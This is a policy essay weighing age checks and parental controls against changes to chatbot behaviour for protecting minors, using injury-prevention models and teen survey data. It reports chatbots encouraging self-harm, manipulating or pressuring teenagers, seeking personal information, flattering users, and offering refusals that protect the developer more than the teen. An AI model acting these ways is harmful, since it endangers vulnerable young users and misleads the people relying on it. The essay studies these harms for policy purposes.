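# Protecting Minors from AI Harm: Age Gates and Parental Controls Compared with Changes to the AI Itself

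## Injury-prevention frameworks and the two kinds of safeguard

AI chatbots are programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Some, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are general assistants. Others, such as Character.AI, let people talk with invented characters. A companion chatbot is one that somebody uses for an ongoing personal relationship, often as a friend or partner. General assistants can also be used this way. Several young people have died by suicide after destructive conversations with chatbots. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), collects press reports of such cases.

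Companies and lawmakers can protect minors with two kinds of safeguard. Access-layer safeguards control who may use a product or feature, through age checks, the exclusion of minors and parental controls. Behaviour-layer safeguards change what the product does, through model training, filters on replies or app design. Specialists in injury prevention have faced much the same choice with medicines, swimming pools and cars, and have developed some frameworks for thinking about it.

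Suppose a 14-year-old is typing to a chatbot at one in the morning about how badly things are going, and the conversation turns to hurting herself. An age check would have acted months earlier, when she opened the account, and either turned her away or let her through because she gave a false birth year. A parental control could have closed the app at ten o'clock. A separate version for teenagers would let her talk and hold the chatbot to stricter rules, but only if the company had worked out that she was a teenager. A universal safeguard, which changes the chatbot's behaviour for users of every age, would act in the reply. The chatbot would not go along with the idea, and would steer her towards a person who can help.

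If the age check works, she is not in that conversation. Whether she is safer depends on what she does instead. She might go to sleep, text a friend, or open another chatbot that has no age check.

### What minors do with chatbots, and the harm they report

The debate is mostly about four harms: encouragement of self-harm, sexual content, dependence on the chatbot, and dangerous advice, for example about drugs or illegal acts. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 64% used chatbots, about three in ten used them daily, and 12% had turned to one for emotional support or advice. Far more used them for schoolwork or to look things up.

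Stated minimum ages have also not kept younger children from using chatbots. Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children by the online-safety advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot by March 2026, though some of that use may have been on school accounts or with a parent's help.

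Sameer Hinduja and Justin Patchin, two criminologists, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 3,466 Americans aged 13 to 17. Just over 60% had used a conversational chatbot. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Why Young Teens Are Vulnerable to Conversational AI*, 47.1% reported at least one harm or risk. The most common was a request for personal information that made the teenager uncomfortable (32.3%). Teenagers also reported feeling manipulated or pressured by a chatbot (23.1%), encouragement to act unethically or illegally (18.7%), prompts towards risky behaviour (15.2%), messages about self-harm (14.7%) and suicidal messages (13.0%). Thirteen-year-olds reported most of these more often than older teenagers did.

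It is unclear which group these percentages describe. Florida Atlantic University's *60% of U.S. Teens Have Tried AI Chatbots, 11.4% Use Them Daily*, the press release from Hinduja's university, gives the 47.1% figure once as a share of users and once as a share of all the teenagers surveyed. If the base is users, about 28% of American teenagers have met at least one of the thirteen risks in the questionnaire. If the base is the whole sample, about 78% of users have. The first reading seems more likely, though that is a guess. The sources also describe the self-harm risk differently. The abstract refers to exposure to self-harm messages, while the press release and a later review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, refer to chatbots encouraging self-harm, which is narrower and worse.

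Other measurements give smaller numbers. In the Common Sense Media survey, 17% of children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that "wasn't OK" or was not meant for their age. That figure comes from a single question, whereas Hinduja and Patchin asked about thirteen risks, which probably explains some of the gap. Estimates of emotional use vary just as widely. Almost half of the users in Hinduja and Patchin's sample, or roughly 30% of all teenagers, had sought emotional or mental health support, while Pew's figure is 12%. AJMC's *AI Chatbot Use for Mental Health Advice Rises Sharply Among US Youth* (2026) reports an estimate in between, 19.2% of adolescents and young adults in 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier.

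In *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (2026), Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, and her colleagues analysed young people's keystrokes instead of asking them what they typed. They found rather little explicit seeking of support, but they did find sexual, romantic and violent themes, especially among younger users. Their sample was not representative, and they did not measure what happened to the children after risky conversations.

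On dependence, 20% of children who use AI told Common Sense Media that going without it for a month would be hard, as did 42% of daily users. On dangerous advice, the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* cites a test in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm and received harmful content 44% of the time. The review also reports that newer models respond much better than older ones when a simulated teenager mentions suicide directly.

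None of this establishes how much harm chatbots cause. A survey of 5,500 schoolchildren by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found more suicidal thoughts and attempts among those who turn to AI when in distress. JED's research director told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI makes students worse or distressed students seek out AI. Maheux thinks both may be true. JCOTS found little evidence of a causal effect across the whole population. So nobody can say how many injuries a given safeguard would prevent, but injury researchers have good tools for studying what proportion of the harm it would remove.

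### Haddon's model of injury

For much of the twentieth century, accident researchers looked mainly for the mistake that started an accident. William Haddon, a US physician who became president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, thought this was the wrong place to look. His model comes from the study of infectious disease, in which a host (the person), an agent (the germ) and an environment together determine whether somebody falls ill. In most injuries the agent is energy, such as mechanical energy in a car crash or heat in a burn. Haddon's *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* insists on separating the agent from the thing that carries it. A car carries mechanical energy much as a mosquito carries the malaria parasite, and many preventive measures have to work on the carrier.

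In 1942 Hugh De Haven, a researcher at Cornell, published an analysis of people who had survived falls from 50 to 150 feet. Haddon concluded from this work that most people who died in car crashes would have lived if manufacturers had designed cars to protect them on impact, even with drivers making the same mistakes.

The model also divides time into the periods before, during and after the event. Baker and Haddon (1974), in *Reducing Injuries and Their Results*, illustrate the three phases with polio. Before the vaccine, parents kept children away from swimming pools and crowds during epidemics to avoid exposure to the virus. Vaccination stops the virus from causing paralysis in a child who is exposed. Treatment and rehabilitation limit the damage in a child who is already ill. Keeping a child away from the pool is an access measure, and it was reasonable when nothing better existed.

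For a chatbot, the host is the minor and the carrier is the product. The agent is the harmful exchange, such as a reply that encourages self-harm, a sexual role-play, or an open-ended conversation that is hard to leave. The environment includes the bedroom, the phone, the family, the law and other chatbots on the market.

The analogy is inexact in two ways. Haddon's agent is something without which the specific injury cannot occur, but teenagers harmed themselves long before chatbots existed. He also proposed limiting "injury" to damage that shows within 48 hours, which would exclude dependence, which develops over weeks or months. The model works better as a checklist of places to intervene than as a theory of why a teenager comes to harm.

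Haddon's fullest checklist, from 1973, has ten countermeasures. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) quotes the fifth, separation in space or time. Haddon's example was the evacuation of the Bikini islanders. The table pairs each countermeasure with a physical example and a possible counterpart for chatbots.

| Countermeasure | Physical example | Counterpart for a chatbot |
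|---|---|---|
| 1. Do not create the hazard | Not making gunpowder | No romantic role-play for anyone |
| 2. Reduce the amount of it | Cars with a lower top speed | A cap on the length of a session |
| 3. Prevent its release | Safety catch on a gun | Training the model not to encourage self-harm |
| 4. Slow or spread its release | Cloth that burns slowly | Breaks in long conversations |
| 5. Separate people from it in space or time | Power lines out of reach | Minimum age; night-time curfew |
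| 6. Put a barrier in between | Guardrail | Filter that stops a harmful reply before it appears |
| 7. Soften the contact | Padded dashboard | A less human manner, which invites less attachment |
| 8. Strengthen the person | Treating osteoporosis | Lessons on how chatbots work |
| 9. Respond quickly to damage | Ambulance | Alert to a parent; handover to a crisis line |
| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Hospital care | Therapy |

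Age checks and exclusion both fall under the fifth countermeasure, separation, and most of the other nine belong to the behaviour layer. That is a reason to consider safeguards other than age gates, but it does not show that age gates are weak, because separation is sometimes by far the best of the ten.

### Measures that work without anyone's effort

Baker and Haddon firmly preferred passive countermeasures to active ones. A passive measure, such as purifying the public water supply, protects people without repeated action by them or their parents. An active measure, such as telling households to boil their water, works only if someone sets it up or does something each time.

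Their evidence came from seat belts. Researchers showed a professionally made television campaign for belts to only some households in a community with two cable systems, and belt use did not rise. Manufacturers then fitted 1972 cars with buzzers and warning lights, but most people found ways round them. In 1974, manufacturers introduced a lock that stopped the engine from starting until front-seat occupants had handled their belts in the right order. About half of drivers in those cars wore belts, against a quarter in cars without the lock. This crude device was a big improvement but still left almost half of drivers unprotected, whereas airbags needed no cooperation from occupants.

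A measure's layer does not determine whether it is passive. A pool fence is a passive access measure because it works all day as long as nobody props the gate open. An age check that the company runs on every account asks little of parents, although a determined teenager may get around it, as drivers did with the buzzer. Parental controls are active almost by definition, while a change to how the model replies is passive for everyone.

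A change to the AI itself can also reach users faster than airbags could. Baker and Haddon warned that it would take years for most cars on the road to have any new safety device, whereas a company that runs its chatbot on its own servers can apply a change to every conversation within days.

Safety engineers have a similar preference in workplaces, which they call the "hierarchy of controls". It is best to eliminate the hazard, and next best to substitute something less dangerous. Then come engineering controls, such as a guard on a saw, followed by administrative controls, which are rules, training and limits on working hours. Protective equipment that each worker must remember to wear comes last. A milder version of the AI for teenagers is a substitution, a filter on its replies is an engineering control, and a family rule about bedtime is an administrative control.

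Exclusion is harder to rank. It resembles elimination when it keeps a minor from using the chatbot, but it leaves the chatbot and its competitors in place. For a teenager who gets past the age check, exclusion is only a rule, which puts it near the bottom of the hierarchy.

### A Haddon matrix for a chatbot

The Haddon matrix is a grid that crosses the three phases with the parts of the model, and injury researchers use it to spot gaps. In the version below, the event is the harmful exchange.

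| Phase | The minor and family | The chatbot | The surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Lessons about AI; talks with parents | Training against harmful replies; no features that prolong conversations (behaviour) | Age checks; exclusion of minors; parental curfews and time limits (access) |
| During | Recognising that something is wrong and stopping | Filters on replies; breaks; referral to a crisis line (behaviour); stricter version for teenagers (both layers) | Live alert to a parent (access); another person in the house |
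| After | Telling a trusted adult; treatment | Correcting the model after a reported failure (behaviour) | Crisis services; a parent's review of the account (access); reporting of incidents to a regulator |

Most of the protection the access layer provides falls in one cell, before anything has happened. If the 14-year-old gets past the age check, nothing else in that layer helps her unless a parent has set up alerts. The behaviour layer includes safeguards in every row.

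The safeguards in the bottom row are weak in practice. Common Sense Media found that only 33% of children who had seen something inappropriate from a chatbot told a trusted adult, while 53% did not. JCOTS says that independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots are lacking. Companies may therefore not hear about many of the failures they need to correct.

The matrix does not show which cell should get the money, and it can mislead because it is easy to fill with well-meant education. *Social Determinants of Health and Injury Among Children* (Goodon, Gawaziuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,853 children hospitalized for injuries in Manitoba with 49,442 uninjured children, then used a Haddon matrix to propose measures for the groups at highest risk. Ten of its twelve proposals are purely active and the other two are partly active. Something similar may happen with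 chatbots, because advice to parents costs little and nobody objects to it.

Baker and Haddon offer a better rule, which is to choose the measures that reduce harm the most, whichever cause seems most important. An airbag protects both a drunk driver and a driver who hits ice. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to encourage self-harm protects a teenager whether her distress came from the chatbot or from school. The unsettled argument about causation matters more for exclusion than for this safeguard, because keeping a distressed teenager away from a chatbot helps less if the chatbot was not making her worse.

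### Four options that debate often merges

People who call for "protecting kids from AI" may mean any of four policies. The first excludes minors from a whole product or from a feature such as open-ended chat with characters. The second, age-conditioned behaviour, changes how the product responds to users judged to be minors. The third gives parents controls, such as time limits, alerts and the power to switch features off. The fourth is universal safeguards, which a company applies to all users without asking their age.

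A separate version for teenagers depends on both layers. The access layer identifies who is a minor, and the behaviour layer makes the version they get safer. A carefully designed teenage version does nothing for a 14-year-old the system mistakes for a 25-year-old, and perfect age checks are useless if the teenage version gives the same bad answers as the adult one.

Any safeguard that depends on age needs age assurance, which covers any method of establishing how old a user is. Self-declaration accepts the age the user states. Age verification takes it from an authoritative record such as an identity document. Age estimation judges it from physical features such as the face or voice, and age prediction, also called age inference, judges it from how someone uses an account. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, count parental control and consent as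 a further approach. They also distinguish the method from where the check happens, which can be the service, the user's device or a digital credential the user carries.

European Commission guidelines set five tests for age-check methods: accuracy, reliability, resistance to circumvention, intrusiveness and non-discrimination. These can conflict. Identity documents are accurate, but requiring them excludes people without them and exposes the personal data of those who do have them. Age prediction requires no action from users, but it involves analysing their behaviour and misclassifies some adults and minors. In the United Kingdom, self-declaration is not a sufficient age check for access to pornography.

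A company can also avoid most of this by changing the default. The UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, as Lueks and colleagues describe it, lets services that children are likely to use either treat all users as children or find a reliable way to tell children from adults. Treating everyone as a child makes the teenage version a universal safeguard. How much adults lose as a result depends on the harm being prevented. Hardly any adult loses something of value when a chatbot stops encouraging self-harm. But many adults want sexual content and may lawfully have it, so a rule restricting it for minors probably does require some knowledge of age.

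Parental controls depend on parents knowing that their children use AI. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports that 64% of teenagers in the Pew survey said they used chatbots, while 51% of parents thought their teenager did. Among children aged 9 to 17, 44% told Common Sense Media that no parent had ever talked to them about using AI safely.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether to exclude minors. Common Sense Media, in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026), considers AI companionship unsafe for anyone under 18. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Conversational AI and young people's mental health*, think events have made it moot whether adolescents should use general chatbots for support, and that the useful question is how to shape the systems. They want chatbots to connect adolescents with proven forms of help. They also criticize current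 safeguards, because refusing to talk or handing out a crisis number may protect the developer but still leave the teenager with nothing she can use that night.

The two positions are compatible in principle, since one could ban AI companionship for minors and improve everything else. But that requires distinguishing companion chatbots from other chatbots, and JCOTS concluded that this distinction is not meaningful for policy, because people use general assistants for companionship too and the risks come from the same technology and design features. If JCOTS is right, as it seems to be, keeping minors away from AI companionship means either keeping them off nearly all chatbots or changing how those chatbots behave. JCOTS recommends reducing extreme harms for all users and aiming rules at design features.

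### A simple model of net harm

Some arithmetic helps to show which factors matter in choosing between the two kinds of safeguard. Suppose that every minor who uses a product faces the same expected harm from it, and that a minor who stops using it faces none. Set the total harm before any safeguard at 1.

A gate blocks a share b of minors. Those who get past it by circumvention, or whom it never checks, make up the remaining 1 − b, and their harm does not change. Of the blocked minors, a share d move to another product. This is displacement. The substitute carries a relative risk r, where r = 1 means it is exactly as harmful as the original and r = 2 means it is twice as harmful. Total harm after the gate is then (1 − b) + b·d·r, and subtracting that from 1 gives the net reduction:

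net reduction from a gate = b(1 − d·r)

A change in behaviour is simpler. Let u be its coverage, meaning the share of minors' use that it reaches, and e its efficacy, the share of harm it prevents where it does reach. If nobody leaves because of the change:

net reduction from a behaviour change = u·e

Two invented examples show how much the answer can vary. In the first, a weak gate blocks 20% of minors, and half of those blocked switch to a substitute that is one and a half times as risky. The gate removes 0.2 × (1 − 0.75), or 5% of the harm. A behaviour change that reaches 80% of use and halves the harm there removes 40%. Even if nobody had switched, the gate would have removed only 20%, so displacement is not the main problem in this case.

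In the second example, a strong gate blocks 90% of minors, and a fifth of those blocked switch to a substitute that is no worse than the original. The gate removes 0.9 × (1 − 0.2), or 72%, of the harm. A mediocre behaviour change, with 80% coverage and 30% efficacy, removes 24%. If the substitute were twice as risky, the gate would still remove 54%. The gate is therefore the better choice for someone who believes age checks can be strong and doubts that companies can train models to behave well.

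When d·r equals 1, the gate does not reduce overall harm, however many minors it blocks, and above 1 it increases harm. For example, if half of the blocked minors switch to a substitute twice as risky as the original, the gate has no net benefit.

The version for teenagers fits the formula u·e, where the age check determines the coverage, u. A system that correctly identifies 60% of minors and halves the harm to them prevents 30% of the total harm to minors. If some teenagers leave because they dislike the restricted version, the formula must include d and r again.

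The two layers also interact, because making a product safer weakens the case for sending minors away from it, at least while its rivals stay as they were. Suppose a company has already made the 40% reduction from the first example, and its competitors have changed nothing. A competitor that used to be equally risky is now about 1.67 times as risky as the improved product. If the company then adds a gate and 60% of the blocked minors switch to that competitor, d·r is 1 and the gate does not reduce the harm to them. Before the improvement, the same gate would have removed 40% of that harm.

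In practice, u depends on how concentrated the market is. When Common Sense Media asked children aged 9 to 17 which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's tools, counting the AI summaries in its search engine. Two companies could therefore reach the main tool of nearly two-thirds of children. A gate at those two companies would have the same limit, and the teenagers it displaced would go to the smaller products outside it.

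Harm is almost certainly not proportional to use, and assuming that it is probably makes the gate look more effective than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of minors suffer half of the harm and are the most determined to get past an age check. A gate that stops 80% of the others and none of that tenth blocks 72% of minors but removes only 40% of the harm, even if nobody switches. Behaviour changes have a related weakness. A filter that catches a blunt statement in a short test may miss the same thought when it emerges over weeks of conversation, which is how a heavily dependent user would probably express it.

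The model also leaves out benefits. An age gate blocks any real help a chatbot gives, along with the harm. Among the young people who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot, 91.7% said it had helped, according to AJMC, although chatbots' tendency to agree with their users may inflate that figure.

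## Medicine caps, pool fences and drinking ages

People who work on injuries often say it is better to change the product than to restrict the person, and Baker and Haddon make a similar case for passive measures. The record of physical injury supports only part of this view. Some product changes have saved many children, but so have some age limits. Two of the best-known product changes, the medicine cap and the pool fence, are really gates, since they restrict children's access to the medicine or the pool.

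### Medicine caps

In the early 1970s the United States began to require child-resistant packaging for medicines and household chemicals that could poison a young child. The requirement covered prescription drugs from 1974. *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (Rodgers, 1996) estimated that by 1992 it had prevented about 460 deaths among children under five who accidentally swallowed these drugs, or 45% of the deaths projected without the new caps. This is equivalent to 1.40 fewer deaths per million children each year (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.95). The estimate is based on yearly death rates from 1964 to 1992 and adjusts for changes in how many prescription drugs Americans took and for the long-run trend in safety.

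Rodgers had no comparison group, so other changes around 1974 that the model left out could explain some of the fall. Still, 45% is a better guide to the caps' effect than the raw counts, which overstate it because some of the decline would have happened anyway. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities from 1972 2018* shows that deaths of under-fives from all the regulated products fell 89%, from 216 in 1972 to about 24 a year in 2016–2018.

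A child-resistant medicine cap is hard to classify as either an access control or a product change. The manufacturer changes the package for nearly every buyer, but the pills inside are just as poisonous as before. The cap limits access to people who can open it, which takes most adults a few seconds. It requires no proof of age and collects no data.

The legal standard for medicine caps allows error rates that resemble those of an age check. CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* states that at least 85% of the children in a test must fail to open the package in the first five minutes, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten. At least 90% of adults must open it within five minutes. The children tested are between 42 and 51 months old, according to the Federal Register (1995). A cap can therefore meet the standard even if one child in five opens it and one adult in ten can't open it in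 time.

A cap that some children can open can still prevent a lot of deaths, because a delay of a few minutes is often long enough for an adult to walk in. A 2026 review, *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, describes the caps as mainly a way of delaying the child. The review also reports that more than half of child poisonings involve substances in packaging that meets the standard, but this mostly reflects how common the packaging is. If nine-tenths of household medicines were in such packaging and half of poisonings involved it, a medicine in the packaging would be only one-ninth as likely to poison a child as a medicine outside it.

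Chatbots cannot have an equivalent of the child-resistant cap. The cap works because a four-year-old is worse than an adult at pushing down and turning it. A 14-year-old types at least as well as an adult, and no test of skill separates the two, so a company that wants to treat them differently has to find out users' ages.

### The lulling effect

W. Kip Viscusi, an economist, argued in the 1980s that the caps had not reduced poisonings and had probably increased them. Wichita Liberty's *Regulations, even well-intentioned, may be dangerous*, a blog post, reprints his conclusion. Between 1971 and 1980, poisonings of under-fives by painkillers rose from 1.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 children. Growing sales explained some of this, but 47% of the rise came from an unexplained upward shift that began in 1972, when caps became compulsory for aspirin. The trend in aspirin poisonings did not change at all.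 Viscusi put the net result at 3,500 additional poisonings a year. (The blog turns these into 3,500 deaths, which is impossible, since all the regulated products together killed 216 young children in 1972.)

He called the mechanism a lulling effect. Parents who think a bottle is childproof are less careful about where they leave it and whether they close it, and they also become less careful with products that have no special cap. Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, concluded more generally that technological fixes can lose some or all of their benefit this way.

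It is hard to fully accept both Viscusi's conclusion and Rodgers's, but Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which do little damage, while Rodgers counted deaths. A child who swallows one tablet before somebody intervenes counts as one poisoning, and so does a child who empties the bottle. If caps slow children down, deaths could fall a good deal while the number of poisonings hardly changed. Viscusi also conceded that he could not separate the effect of the regulation from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. This weakens his argument considerably, because it rests on an unexplained shift in a trend.

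Another possible explanation for the open bottles is that the caps were annoying. An easier cap would solve that problem, but it would not help if parents were complacent, and might make them more so. The regulator acted as if annoyance was the cause. In new test rules, CPSC (1995) replaced the younger adults on its test panels with people aged 60 to 75, and its chairman, Ann Brown, argued that adults would use caps properly if they could open them easily.

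Later evidence fits the regulator's view fairly well, but it also shows how much the cap still depends on adults. For *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues questioned 4,496 people who had called five US poison centres in 2017 because a child of five or under had got at some pills. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription drugs, somebody had already taken the medicine out of its original packaging. People who had moved pills to another container had usually put them in a pill organiser. Parents mostly said they moved pills to help them remember a dose or to make travelling easier, and over half of grandparents' transfers were to help them remember. Few of these people sound lulled into carelessness. Agarwal and colleagues suggest packaging that seals each dose separately, so that the barrier stays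 in place until someone takes the pill.

Viscusi's strong claim, that the caps did more harm than good, probably doesn't fit the data on deaths. A weaker version, that adults become less careful and so undo some of the protection, is very plausible and applies to both layers of protection for chatbots. A parent has less reason to ask what a child is doing with a company's product after hearing that the company checks ages or has a safe version for teenagers.

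### Pool fences and window guards

A pool fence also restricts access by ability, keeping out anyone too small to work the latch without changing the pool itself. *Fencing which completely encloses all sides of a swimming pool*, a summary by Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found no trials but three case-control studies, which compare cases of drowning or near-drowning with similar children or pools where none occurred. The odds of drowning or near-drowning in a fenced pool were 0.27 times those in an unfenced one (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.47). Because drowning is rare, this means a fence prevents roughly three-quarters of cases.

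The odds of drowning in a pool fenced on all four sides were 0.17 times those in a pool with a three-sided fence, where the house forms the fourth side and children can reach the water through the back door. The exact figure deserves some caution, because the confidence interval is wide (0.07 to 0.44) and owners who build a full fence may also watch their children more closely. Lower odds with a full fence are hardly surprising, though, since most of the children at risk live in the house.

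Australia adopted pool fencing early. According to *Improving Pool Fencing Legislation in Queensland, Australia*, seven children a year were drowning in Brisbane at the height of the problem in the 1970s, compared with nine in the whole country in 2015–16. The article stresses that a fence works only if it is in good repair, has no gaps beneath it and has a gate that closes and latches by itself. Without that gate, the fence would no longer be a passive measure.

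New York City's window guards come closer to changing the hazard, since they stop a window from opening far enough for a child to fall out. According to Crist's report for Reuters Health, the city began in 1972 with a pilot in the Bronx that combined free guards with radio and television advertising. Falls decreased by about 40% in the following years. In 1976 the city required landlords to install guards in apartments with young children. Reported falls dropped from 217 that year to 9 in 2016, and deaths from 24 to 2.

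Toprani, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *New York City's window guard policy*, credit the rule with a dramatic and lasting reduction in falls. But their paper is a history of the programme with no control group, so it can't rule out other causes, such as New Yorkers buying air conditioners and shutting their windows over the same forty years. Columbia University Medical Center's *Columbia Study Shows Ethnic Disparities In Injuries Due To Falls From Buildings* (2004), which describes hospital data from 27 states, provides a partial check. The city's rate of falls from buildings was nearly half the national average, even though far more of its residents lived in large apartment blocks. The rest of New York State, which had no such law, was close to the national average, so a nationwide change would not easily explain the city's lower rate.

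The guards also depend, loosely, on knowing somebody's age. Every year the landlord must send each tenant a form asking whether a child under eleven lives there, and the tenant can also ask for guards for any other reason. Self-declaration works here because a parent has no motive to lie, but a teenager entering a birth year for a chatbot usually has one.

The city put legal pressure on landlords, who could install window guards once and leave them in place. From 1986, a landlord who had not installed approved guards was liable if a child fell. The programme that gave out free guards in the early 1970s had reached only the families it found, 4,200 by the end of 1975.

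### Smaller packs of painkillers

The clearest example of changing the product for everyone is the UK's September 1998 limit on how much paracetamol and aspirin a shop could sell in one pack. The limit applied regardless of who the buyer was or why they wanted the medicine. Someone who took an overdose on impulse would probably have less in the house.

*UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton and colleagues, 2004) compared the years before and after the legislation. Suicides involving paracetamol and salicylates (the group that includes aspirin) fell by 22% in the first year (95% confidence interval 11% to 32%), and the reduction lasted for the next two years. Liver unit admissions and liver transplants for paracetamol damage fell by around 30% over four years. Some people switched to ibuprofen, another painkiller, and ibuprofen overdoses increased, with little or no effect on deaths.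 In the model of net harm, this is displacement to a substitute with a low relative risk, r.

Other researchers doubt that the law caused the fall in deaths. In *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, Morgan and colleagues (2007) compared the fall in paracetamol deaths with what other trends would predict, and found little evidence that the rules had caused it. A commentary on their study, *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, reports that most studies showed small favourable effects, while two from Scotland showed none. It adds that poor compliance by shops may explain the limited effects better than any flaw in the idea.

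The effect of smaller medicine packs is still debated. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, pooled the findings of 20 systematic reviews and concluded that smaller packs reduced hospital admissions for self-poisoning but had mixed effects on deaths. They rated 12 of the 20 reviews as critically low in quality. The evidence for smaller packs, the purest product change in this group, is therefore weaker than the evidence for the cap or the fence, which are both gates.

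Steeg and colleagues also looked at whether people who were blocked in one place went to another. Suicides fell at railway stations that had put up barriers between platform and track, and researchers saw no sign that people went to other stations, though there were few studies. This suggests that a person in crisis does not always find another way.

Smaller packs also do nothing about the distress that leads people to overdose. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes* (2026), a study of hospital records in New South Wales, found that many patients poisoned themselves again. It concludes that limits on pack size will probably do little to prevent these repeat poisonings, and calls for better aftercare as well. Stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm likewise does little to relieve the user's distress.

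Product changes can also hurt children when engineers design them around adults. Early airbags saved adult lives but increased the risk of injury to children, according to *From Innovation to Impact*, an article from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The engineers had paid too little attention to how children sit and how their bodies differ from adults'.

### Age limits on drinking and driving

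Minimum drinking ages work well, which counts against the usual claim that restricting the person works badly if the product stays the same. US states raised and lowered their drinking ages at different times in the 1970s and 1980s, which gave researchers something close to an experiment. Shults and colleagues (2001), in *Reviews of Evidence Regarding Interventions to Reduce Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, found that alcohol-related crashes in the affected age groups changed by roughly 10% to 16%, falling when a state raised the age and rising when it lowered it.

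*The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality* (Carpenter and Dobkin, 2009) compared Americans just under 21 with those just over it. The two groups are much alike, except that the older one can legally buy alcohol, so any sudden change at that birthday is probably due to the law. The number of days on which people drank jumped by 21%, and the death rate jumped by 9%, mainly through road crashes, suicides and deaths from alcohol itself. This is stronger evidence than any of the product studies offer, because a gradual trend in safety or medicine cannot produce a jump on a birthday. But it applies to people close to 21 and is much weaker evidence about 15-year-olds.

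The law achieves this even though many 20-year-olds still drink. The 21% jump in drinking days at the 21st birthday implies that the law had been cutting them by only about 17%. That modest reduction goes with a death rate about 8% lower than it would otherwise be.

These percentages can't be compared with those for caps, because Rodgers's 45% is a share of deaths from one kind of poisoning, while Carpenter and Dobkin's 9% is a share of deaths from every cause. Absolute numbers are more informative. In the period Carpenter and Dobkin studied, about 90 in 100,000 Americans aged around 21 died each year, so 9% is roughly 80 deaths per million people. The medicine cap prevented 1.4 per million. The difference is largely because alcohol kills far more young adults than prescription pills ever killed toddlers, but it shows that an age limit many people evade can still prevent more deaths than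 a very effective barrier to a much smaller hazard.

Graduated driver licensing is a gentler age rule because it lets teenagers drive but keeps them out of the most dangerous conditions. New drivers practise under supervision, then drive alone with limits on night driving and young passengers, and later get a full licence. Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011), in *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, compared US states over two decades. The strongest programmes were associated with a 26% lower rate of fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but a 12% higher rate among 18-year-olds, so part of the harm seems to have been delayed. One possible reason is that some teenagers wait until 18, when the restrictions usually end, and then start driving with less practice. An evaluation that looked only at 16-year-olds would have missed this, and the same could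 happen with a chatbot age limit if an evaluation counted only users below it.

Minimum ages for buying alcohol and for driving are enforced in ways that are hard to copy online. A shop assistant or barman sees the buyer's face, can ask for ID, and works for a business that may lose its licence to sell alcohol. Police can stop a driver and ask for a driving licence. Neither activity has many easy substitutes. A 17-year-old who cannot buy beer may get it from an older friend, but has no free and nearly identical alternative. A 15-year-old who cannot drive mostly takes the bus or gets a lift.

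Australia's government has defended its minimum age of 16 for social media accounts by comparing it to the drinking age. In *Protecting Australian kids from social media harm*, written the week the rule began, Prime Minister Albanese (2025) argued that the legal drinking age of 18 still has value even though teenagers occasionally get a drink. InDaily Qld's *PM to intensify teen social media crackdown ‘leading the world’* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in June 2026, after a study found that most under-16s were still using social media.

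Albanese is right that a rule can work even if some people evade it, and Carpenter and Dobkin's results illustrate this well. But the case for the drinking age is that it measurably reduces drinking. That evidence does not support a rule that most of its targets evade, with little change in how much they use the product. Albanese's second argument is stronger. A national rule gives parents something to point to, so a child without an account is not the odd one out. A drinking age may work partly in this way too, though none of these studies isolates the effect.

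### Where the comparison with chatbots is weak

Poisons and alcohol can be measured in doses. A doctor can test how much of a drug is in a child's blood, and a government can calculate how much a smaller pack removes. There is no such unit for harmful conversation. Hours of use are a poor substitute because an hour of algebra would count the same as an hour of sexual role-play, and a single reply at a bad moment may matter more than either. This makes it hard to measure how much a change in a chatbot's behaviour has reduced exposure, and even harder to measure its effect on injuries.

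The children also differ in how determined they are. A toddler who finds a bottle of pills was not looking for it and will not go looking for another. This explains much of the success of caps and fences, so their effect sizes are probably a poor guide to how well a gate would work against a teenager who wants to get in. Drinkers and drivers are a better comparison because they want what the rule denies them. But getting round the rule is much harder for them than for somebody who can open another chatbot in a minute, often for free. Under the British painkiller law, the substitute happened to be less harmful, whereas a teenager who leaves a well-run chatbot may end up with a worse one.

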